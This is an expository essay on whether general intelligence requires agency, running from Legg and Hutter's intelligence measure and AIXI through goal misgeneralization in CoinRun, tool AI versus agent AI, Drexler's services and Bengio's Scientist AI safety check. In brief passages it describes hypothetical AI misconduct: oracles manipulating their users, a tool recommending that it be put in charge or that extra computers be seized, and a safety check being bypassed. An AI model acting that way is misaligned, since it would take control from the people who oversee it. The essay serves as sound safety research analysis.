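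People may resemble the specialist in the most complex environment. Our surroundings are presumably far more complex than the simplest that a program could describe, and much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. A high Υ is therefore not the same as AGI in the usual sense, which is the ability to do most of what people can do.

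### AIXI

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible Υ. At every step it considers all the environments that could have produced its history, and weights each environment by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history. It then works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose that only two descriptions of the environment remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter description, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.6 and pressing the right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the right button gives 0.9 and the left nothing. If AIXI has only one press, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the left button and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the right, so it presses left. If it has more presses, it also takes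 into account what it would learn from each button.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never finish, and no general method can identify them all. Even if the complexities were known, the planning would be infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about a trillion futures only 20 steps ahead, and AIXI would have to evaluate them for every environment.

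For the same reason, nobody can compute an agent's exact Υ. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. They do not consider it a flaw that one can only approximate the definition, and they compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check either.

### How an oracle can count as an agent

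The equation seems to make agency part of the definition of intelligence, since only a policy has a Υ value, but it requires very little of an agent. The program that prints the digits of the square root of *e* has a policy and therefore a score, though its output doesn't depend on its environment and it pursues no goal.

A pure predictor also qualifies as an agent. A program that has to continue the sequence a, d, g, j observes the letters, acts by predicting "m", and receives a reward for being right. Its predictions don't affect which letters come next, so Legg and Hutter call this a passive environment. An oracle fits the same description, since its answers are its actions and it receives a reward for each correct one.

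Legg and Hutter thought a test needed more than passive environments, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". One of their active environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then receive a much larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. An oracle could correctly predict what would follow from climbing, but it would earn no reward unless somebody treated one of its answers as a move. If a person asks it for the best move and then makes that move, the person and the oracle together play well. Whether the oracle should get the score depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent, as it does for a coding agent made up of a network and a scaffold.

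The definition therefore gives an oracle a score rather than excluding it, and sets no minimum score for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter also discussed Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace Turing's test with text compression. A program that predicts text well can compress it well, because it needs to store only what it could not predict. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's predictions correspond to about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter agreed that an extremely good compressor of dialogue could pass Turing's test, but doubted that it would easily become a general-purpose AI. Language models, which learn by predicting text, later tested that doubt.

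### The choice of reference machine

One of the most damaging criticisms of the measure came from a paper Hutter co-wrote, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which showed that the ranking of agents depends heavily on the reference machine. In the invented case above, suppose that another machine has a short program for the most complex environment and a long one for the simplest, so that their complexities are swapped. The generalist still scores 0.203. The specialist with 0.9, 0.1 and 0 falls from 0.238 to 0.041, and the other specialist rises from 0.028 to 0.225, the highest score of the three.

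Changing the machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. For pure prediction, this change matters little. A predictor that uses these weights sees the correct next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct itself and makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes on the new machine. The change can matter more for an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it took and so may not find out that a different action would have been better.

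Leike and Hutter exploit this difference. They construct a machine that gives great weight to an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, but yields zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built with this machine follows the policy, so it never finds evidence that departing would be safe. If it gives this environment a probability of 99 percent, departing can be worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI will keep to the policy whenever it expects more than that from following it. It might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close as one likes to the maximum.

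Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) comes to the same conclusion. Making the agent explore more would also help, but it might then have to try actions it has good reason to think would be disastrous.

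The objection shows that this measure of intelligence depends on a choice the mathematics leaves open, but intelligence may still have something to do with reaching goals. The objection is also awkward for those who think agency is part of what intelligence is, because the theory is better supported for predictors than for agents.

### Rewards from outside

Another objection is that the measure reduces every goal to a reward that the agent receives. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argue that an agent with one built-in goal would be too limited, and that stating the goal in words would exclude agents that do not understand language. A trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog, for example, but can reward it with food. The dog's goal is always more food in a narrow sense, but in a broad sense it can be any trick the trainer chooses.

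They also admit that rewards do not come from the outside world. When somebody touches a hot stove, the pain comes from the person's own body. A more accurate model would therefore have a separate goal system between the agent and its environment, but they include it in the environment only for convenience. They do not want to give the agent control of it, since a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum reward, which they compare to taking drugs.

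That is a reasonable defence of reward as a way to measure performance, but it does not allow for self-set goals. One definition that Legg and Hutter started from, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, but in their equation the environment determines what counts as success. If the gardener from the introduction neglects her tomatoes to breed a new rose, and the environment rewards only tomatoes, her score falls even if the rose is magnificent. The equation therefore does not support the claim that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals.

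### Intelligence before agents

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's account assumes an agent with a definite boundary, an existing environment and a fixed goal. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to be solved. They argue that a "universal goal" covering everything would not help, because any action that serves part of it would harm some other part. They propose studying how agents, boundaries and goals form, a process they call open-ended intelligence. Their example is a baby, who at first says nothing clear but still learns to talk.

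If Weinbaum and Veitas are right, agency is a product of intelligence, not a precondition for it. This would reverse the order usually assumed, but it is hard to test. They write that one can never speak clearly of open-ended intelligence, and that the fewer assumptions a theory makes, the harder it is to formalize. It is also doubtful that a process must be intelligent to produce intelligent agents. Evolution produced people, but most biologists would not call it intelligent.

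They also object that the definition excludes environments containing other agents whose goals develop during the interaction. This seems too strong, because an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to the whole history. It can therefore include a rival who learns and changes her mind, provided that a computer could in principle simulate her. Their point about who formulates the problem is harder to answer. Deciding that a town needs a bridge takes intelligence too, but the equation measures only how well an agent builds it.

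### What a capable agent must contain

Υ depends only on behaviour, so an impossibly large table of ready-made responses could score as well as a system that reasons. Legg and Hutter accept this. François Chollet later defined intelligence instead by how efficiently a system learns. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach enough different multi-step goals contains a world model, and that one can extract this model from the agent's choices.

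*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an approximation of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken.

Their theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the whole current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent chooses each action from its goal and the history so far, with no randomness. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

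The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that a door sticks, and each push has a 70 percent chance of opening it. An examiner who does not know this gives a robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten tries, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than *r* times. The examiner asks which arm it would raise for different values of *r*. A perfect robot chooses the likelier way:

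| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The robot switches arms at 7, so the examiner can infer that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten. With a hundred tries she could locate the switching point more precisely. She never has to see the door or open up the robot. She can reconstruct the whole environment by asking similar questions about every action in every state.

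An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If the true probability is P, the agent can handle goals of up to *n* subgoals, and δ is the largest shortfall from the best possible chance of success, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. An agent that can manage longer sequences must contain a more accurate model.

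Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. To open the door with a single push, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem is therefore consistent with Brooks's experience with robots like Herbert, which did a few things by reacting to what was in front of them. But it counts against his broader hope that robots could reach general intelligence without models, since a robot able to pursue a wide range of long-term goals would contain a model even if its designers had not built one in.

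The theorem improves on a famous one from 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that, under Conant and Ashby's proof, a controller would count as a model even if it did the same thing in every state.

Some of the assumptions are stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on performance, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only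 in part, and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

"Contain" has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues stress that they have shown the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even the impossibly large table of responses would contain a world model in this sense, because an examiner could work out the probabilities from its entries.

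The theorem also doesn't show the converse, that anything with a world model is an agent. A program that accurately forecasts what would follow from each action has a world model, but it may have no goal and take no action. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models". They add that one can use an accurate model to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. Engineers could therefore turn such an oracle into an agent, but they would have to give it an objective and a planning program.

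The theorem also does not specify how a system must acquire its model, which matters for the claim that building a general intelligence requires agency. The agents in the experiment learned from records of randomly chosen actions and their results. Something had to act to produce those records, but it did not have to be the learner or have a goal.

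## From 2012: Goals learned from reward, and whether a general AI could be only a tool

Legg and Hutter's ideal learner, AIXI, collects as much reward as possible, but no computer can run it. During the 2010s DeepMind, a London company that Legg had co-founded, built programs that learned from reward and ran on real computers. Shakey's operators had typed in its goals, but DeepMind's engineers only chose what would earn reward. Training then adjusted the numbers in a neural network until the program earned more.

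### Learning from a score

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a network that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. At each step it received the last four screens and produced a number for every possible joystick action. The number was the network's prediction of how much reward would follow if it took that action and then played as well as it could, with later reward counting for slightly less. The policy was to take the action with the highest number, apart from some random moves to explore other actions.

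In Breakout, for instance, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 2 for moving left. The paddle moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network predicts 3 for the best action on the next screen. If reward one step later counts 90 percent as much, the first prediction should have been 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The training program adjusts the network to predict slightly more than 2 the next time. Over millions of screens, these corrections spread back from the moments that earn reward to the moves that lead up to them.

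DeepMind used one design for all 49 games but trained a new network for each. In 29 games, the network reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get down several ladders and past a skull before earning any points, and random moves almost never get that far.

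AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also looked ahead. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess but no examples of human play. Its network took in a position and produced a probability for each legal move, together with a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program used these to explore promising continuations, with 800 trials for each move during training. Suppose the network gives a knight move 20 percent, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 480 of the 800 trials on it. Training then shifts the 20 percent towards 60. After the game, training also shifts the forecasts for its positions towards the actual result. As the network's predictions improve, so does the search, which provides better moves for the network to learn from. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero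 won 155 and lost 6.

Both programs pursued their goals very well, but a network that had mastered Breakout had to learn Pong from scratch, and AlphaZero needed separate training for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This is stronger evidence than Walter's tortoises could provide that being good at pursuing a goal does not make a machine able to do many different tasks.

The Atari network's goal is also less obvious than it seems. The training program used the reward, but the finished network played without receiving any. It simply responded to screens in ways that had led to reward during training. Finding out what goal such a network pursues requires observing it in a situation that training did not cover.

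### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

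On every training level, running right to the end had earned the same reward as reaching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

"The end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to keep going right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But another part of the network, called the critic, predicted future reward and had guided the training of the part that chose the actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One could therefore attribute two different goals to the agent,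 going right or reaching the wall, and neither is getting the coin. It is doubtful that "keep going right" is even a goal in the sense of a state to bring about, since the agent showed no sign of having arrived.

A simple success rate would have hidden much of this, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

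More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the training works only if the designers think of the alternative goal, as they easily could here. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although it could use only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

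Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes an agent's design objective, which its makers or evolution selected it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. In CoinRun, the design objective was to get the coin. Running right was a by-product of training, and it fits neither of the kinds of goal distinguished in the introduction very well. Nobody assigned it, and the agent did not form it the way a gardener decides to breed a rose.

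### Whether reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, and three other specialists in learning from reward published "Reward is enough". They start with a squirrel gathering nuts for food. It must recognise the nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and allow for other squirrels that might steal them. One simple reward therefore calls for many abilities if the environment is rich enough. They infer that perception, language, social skill and the other parts of intelligence can all be understood as serving to maximise reward. They conjecture that a sufficiently powerful learner, maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment, would develop general intelligence.

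The main published criticism came from Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough to represent reward. Suppose a hospital robot earns reward for speed and loses it for bumping into people, and training adds the two into one score. If the hospital later decides that bumps matter twice as much, the robot has to learn again from new scores. A robot that keeps separate predictions for speed and bumps can immediately combine them in the new proportion. Vamplew and colleagues think people are more like the second robot, and that this design would also be safer.

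The conjecture also leaves open which reward and which environment would produce general intelligence. Evolution suggests that some combination can do so in a few billion years, but that gives an engineer little help in choosing one. Even if reward is enough, it may not be necessary. The construction claim from the introduction, that building a general intelligence requires agency, needs an argument that no other approach would work, and "Reward is enough" mostly argues that learning from reward would.

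### A tool that only displays its answer

If training can produce goals that nobody intended, one response is to build systems without goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the institute, a small research group that worked on giving safe goals to future AI agents, assumed an AGI would be an agent.

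His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He imagines two programs that both begin by calculating which action would do most for some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action. The tool instead displays it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

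1. Intelligence seems to consist of considering possible actions and scoring them, which comes before carrying any of them out.
2. Programmers can therefore keep the scoring and replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display.
3. A program that only scores and displays is not trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to trick its user.
4. An AGI could therefore be a tool, and would be much safer than an agent.

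If this is right, the necessity claim is false, because a tool could have the range of a general intelligence without being an agent. Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He wrote that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more when that would help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had said that practically all software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a user's approval. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. This is a fair point about software, but it doesn't show that a general tool AI is impossible.

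Yudkowsky's other objections are more fundamental. A program cannot score every possible action, so something has to decide which ones are worth considering, and for hard problems that takes invention. Displaying an answer can also be difficult. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers therefore require plans that the user will understand, the program has to choose what to display by predicting how it will affect a person. He borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and will come soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Karnofsky could insist on a fixed format for explanations, as Google Maps has, but then users would have to take many of the best plans on trust.

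The second step of Karnofsky's argument also depends on programmers being able to find the scoring part in the code, which is easy in Google Maps but much harder in a trained network. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers cannot simply decide to produce docile tools, because training systems to be more effective tends to make them more like agents.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

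The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four types of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their differences are easiest to see if we imagine each one working on better batteries.

| Type | What it is | What it does about batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A system that answers questions | Explains how to make a better one, then waits for another question |
| Genie | A system that carries out a command | Makes the batteries, then waits for another command |
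| Sovereign | A system with an open-ended mandate | Looks after the energy supply for decades and decides when it needs better batteries |
| Tool | Software that its designers did not build to pursue goals | Runs a search for battery designs and displays the result |

Bostrom's oracle may well have a goal, such as giving correct answers, and he worried about how the oracle might pursue it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern, summarises several of these worries. For example, an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

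A tool has no such motive, but Bostrom thought that a powerful search could be dangerous without one. He describes an experiment in which a program searched for a circuit to produce a regular oscillating signal. It found one that worked even though it seemed to lack an essential part. The circuit was using its own tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The program found this circuit without any aim of escaping its limits, by trying many circuits and keeping whatever scored well, and its designers had not thought to exclude radios. A more powerful search for a plan might similarly find one that involves seizing extra computers. Somebody would still have to carry out the plan, so human approval offers some protection, but less if the plan is too complicated to check.

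### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern's essay argues that tools would lose out to agents even if they were safe, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes up half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. A company that removes the person can go much faster. In a reply to Karnofsky's article, a system administrator described the same move from tool to agent on a small scale. He would write a program to answer some question about his computers, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

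The more surprising part is that agents should also be more intelligent:

1. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose only to communicate.
2. Where acting is useless, the best agent therefore does as well as the best tool, and where acting helps, it does better.
3. Acting helps with thinking itself, because a system can choose which data to learn from, which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute.
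4. The best tool will therefore be no more intelligent than the best agent, and probably less.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 a material melts, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. She needs about a thousand tests if she must fix them all in advance, but only ten if she can choose each one after seeing the last, because she can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range.

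But this kind of choice takes very little agency. The chemist's method is a few lines of code and needs no goal beyond finding the melting point. A network that attends to one part of a sentence changes nothing outside itself. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment, only many layers that the program could learn to control. Even if so, a system that controls the inner layers can still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The argument gives good reason to think that a general intelligence must direct its own computation, and probably some of its own experiments, but much less reason to think that it must pursue goals in the wider world. The argument's first step is also weaker in practice than in principle, because a real agent has to learn when not to act and may make serious mistakes while learning.

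*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan will consider all of its user's resources, including itself. Since the tool is one of the most useful of these, the best plan it can recommend may be to put it in charge.

### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, rejects the assumption that general ability has to belong to a single system. He starts from how companies use AI, which is to perform particular services. His main example is language translation. An ideal translator would draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but would use it only to turn one text into another and then stop. A system can therefore know a great deal about the world without pursuing any goal in it beyond a bounded task.

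Developing a new service is also a task, and AI can gradually take over the research, testing and improvement it involves. A collection of services that includes developing new services could eventually cover any task people want done. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI without implying an agent. Agents still exist in this picture, but as products of the services, as cars are products of a car factory.

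Drexler also separates learning from competence. A developer can learn from the experience of a million self-driving cars and send each of them an improved program, so no car has to learn on its own. This helps answer the objection that the frozen system in the introduction was not generally intelligent because it could no longer learn. In Drexler's model, a separate service could do the learning and replace the frozen system with a better one. Drexler allows that training agents in human-like environments may be essential to developing general intelligence, but he thinks the results can still be used in bounded services. He could therefore accept the construction claim while denying the necessity claim.

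Long tasks are harder to divide in this way. If a town wants a bridge, one service can propose designs, another can calculate loads and the council can choose a design. But in a month-long police investigation, one interview can make the rest of the plan useless, so somebody has to keep track of the overall aim and rearrange the work. If a detective does this, the general ability belongs to the detective and the services together. If a coordinating service does it, that service is pursuing an assigned goal over many steps, which is what most people mean by an agent. Drexler denies that a collection of services is one agent maximising one thing, but he lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such collections as a subject for further study.

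### Must a capable system maximise one thing?

Some of Karnofsky's opponents had a broader reason to expect a general AI to be an agent. They argued that any sufficiently capable system must behave as if it maximised a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If so, it is impossible to build a general AI that has no particular goal, whatever its designers intend.

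The usual argument is that a system without such a function can be exploited. Suppose a program trades paintings for a collector. It prefers a portrait to a landscape, the landscape to a still life, and the still life to the portrait, and it will pay £1 to exchange a painting for one it prefers. It begins with the portrait and £100. A dealer who owns the other two paintings makes three offers.

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
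|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portrait and £1 | Still life | £99 |
| 2 | Still life and £1 | Landscape | £98 |
| 3 | Landscape and £1 | Portrait | £97 |

The program now has the painting it started with and £3 less, and the dealer can start again. No utility function over the paintings fits these preferences, because the portrait's number would have to be higher than the landscape's, the landscape's higher than the still life's, and the still life's higher than the portrait's.

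In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, it acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. One condition rules out cycles like this. Another, called completeness, requires that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The exploitation argument is that violating the conditions exposes a system to guaranteed losses, and that a capable system would avoid such losses and so come to meet the conditions.

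Cyclic preferences are a bad idea for anyone who trades. But a system can lose money this way only if it has preferences about what it owns and somebody offers it the right trades. A program that only forecasts the weather has nothing to trade, so it can't lose money this way.

The conclusion may also be empty. Ngo objects that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function, and Karnofsky had said much the same of Google Maps. This is possible because a utility function can assign numbers to whole histories rather than to paintings. If it assigns 1 to every history in which the program accepts all the dealer's offers, and 0 to every other, the program maximises it perfectly even as it loses all its money. Similarly, a robot that only spins on the spot maximises the amount of spinning. To predict how a system will behave, one must restrict what its utility function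 can refer to, for instance to the paintings and money it ends up with. But that requires assuming that the system has preferences about those things and nothing else, which is close to assuming that it is the kind of agent in question.

Incomplete preferences offer another way out. Someone may have no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo and yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra €500 for the Oslo job would make her prefer it, but often it does not. She prefers Oslo with the €500 to Oslo without it, but has no preference between Lisbon and either Oslo offer. No single number for each job can represent these preferences.

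She could be exploited too if she exchanged the Oslo offer with the extra €500 for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for Oslo without the €500, because she would end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that she can avoid this by following a simple rule never to choose an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up Oslo with the €500, she refuses Oslo without it and stays with Lisbon, and she still has no utility function.

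A defender of the original argument can reply that once she has chosen Lisbon, she acts as if she had always ranked it above Oslo. That is true of her later choices in this sequence, but with the same preferences she might have kept the Oslo offer on another day. The argument therefore shows that a capable trader should avoid losing money for nothing, but not that every capable system has one overall goal, or any goal at all.

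### Whether training selects for agency

If logic does not settle the matter, the answer depends on how people train and use AI. Ngo breaks agency down into six traits, each a matter of degree. A highly agentic system represents itself as part of the world, considers long plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, takes account of distant effects, works consistently towards the chosen plan, and adapts it when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation program chooses by outcomes to a small degree, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. A system that answers questions could be very capable without planning or weighing outcomes.

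He argues against expecting an agent because these traits are separate abilities, which a system will not acquire unless training selects for them. The human visual system does sophisticated work without pursuing goals. People tend to assume that understanding the world and changing it go together, but that may only be because evolution selected our ancestors for both. He mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to build into a machine than desires.

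But humans developed their general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment. If researchers copy this by training systems in complex simulated worlds, training will favour those that plan further ahead, because they will generally do better. Customers may also prefer a system that tries to help them understand something over one that only answers accurately. In 2020 Ngo thought it very uncertain which kind of training would produce AGI. On his account, whether an AGI is an agent depends partly on how developers choose to train it.

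### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio with Cohen and colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence, very limited affordances and, if the design works, no goals.

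It would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what caused the available data and weights them by accuracy and simplicity, much as AIXI does. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over all the plausible theories. It can train largely on examples generated by the world model, as AlphaZero trained on games it generated from the rules.

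The averaging matters when a mistake would be serious. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and its operators use Scientist AI as a safety check. One theory of the plant has a probability of 0.8 and implies a 1 percent chance of an explosion. Another has a probability of 0.2 and implies a 40 percent chance. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 9 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the check blocks the action, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would put the risk at 1 percent and allow it.

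Bengio and colleagues think such a system would have no goals, for several reasons. Each question has one correct probability, and training rewards the system only for getting closer to it, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. By contrast, a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs would have a preference of sorts if its designers made mistakes about cats count double. Events in the outside world don't feed back into the training. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't develop a long-term plan.

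Predictions can still influence what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank's customers will withdraw their money, they probably will, and if it forecasts that they won't, they may leave it where it is. Either forecast would be correct once made, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. The proposed solution is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. That question has one correct answer, but it may not accurately predict what happens once people see it.

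In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Much of it was still untested. According to the proposal, researchers had used the methods for weighing theories only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks far smaller than the leading language models. The short-term plan was therefore only to adapt an existing language model into a safety check for AI agents. The full system would need training from scratch with a new method.

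Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI back into an agent. A scaffold would need only to repeat four steps:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask how probable it is that each would lead to the user's goal.
3. Carry out the one with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next set of questions.

If the probabilities for three actions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, choosing the second takes one line of code. The predictor starts afresh with each question, but this makes little difference because the questions now include what happened earlier. The whole system is now an agent by the definition in the introduction, even though its predictor has not changed. The user assigns the system's goal.

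This is Karnofsky's distinction again, with the chosen action executed instead of displayed. It supports his view that most of the intelligence can be in the part that scores the options, at least if the predictor is good enough to foresee the results of long plans and the scaffold lists the right actions to consider. It also means that design alone can't guarantee that the system lacks agency. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withholding any answer that carries too high a risk of harm. They add that this would have to be combined with laws and international treaties, since someone with a copy of the system could leave out the check.

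## From 2018: Mathematical tests of whether a system is an agent

Anyone who tries to build a system without goals, as Bengio and colleagues propose, needs a way to check that it has none. Dennett's intentional stance offered an informal way to do this, by seeing whether assuming that a system has goals helps to predict what it does. From 2018, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere turned this idea into mathematical tests.

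### Device or agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe the same behaviour in two ways. As a device, a system is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". As an agent, it is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. They work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description and compare the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the formula is

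P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Suppose a dot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it takes four steps to the right. A device that moves at random would take those steps with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. An agent might have any of 16 equally likely goals. One goal predicts each step to the right with probability 0.9, and the others rule these steps out, so the agent description gives the path a probability of 0.9⁴/16, or about 0.041. If the dot was equally likely to be an agent or a device before it moved, it is now very probably an agent. But if we also consider a device that always goes right, and give it 1/16 of the weight among devices, the device description gives the path a probability of about 0.066, and the dot is more likely to be a device.

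| Devices considered | Probability of the path for an agent | Probability for a device | Chance that the dot is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement only | 0.041 | 0.004 | 91% |
| Random movement, or "always go right" | 0.041 | 0.066 | 38% |

The dot did exactly the same thing in both rows. Only our list of possible devices changed.

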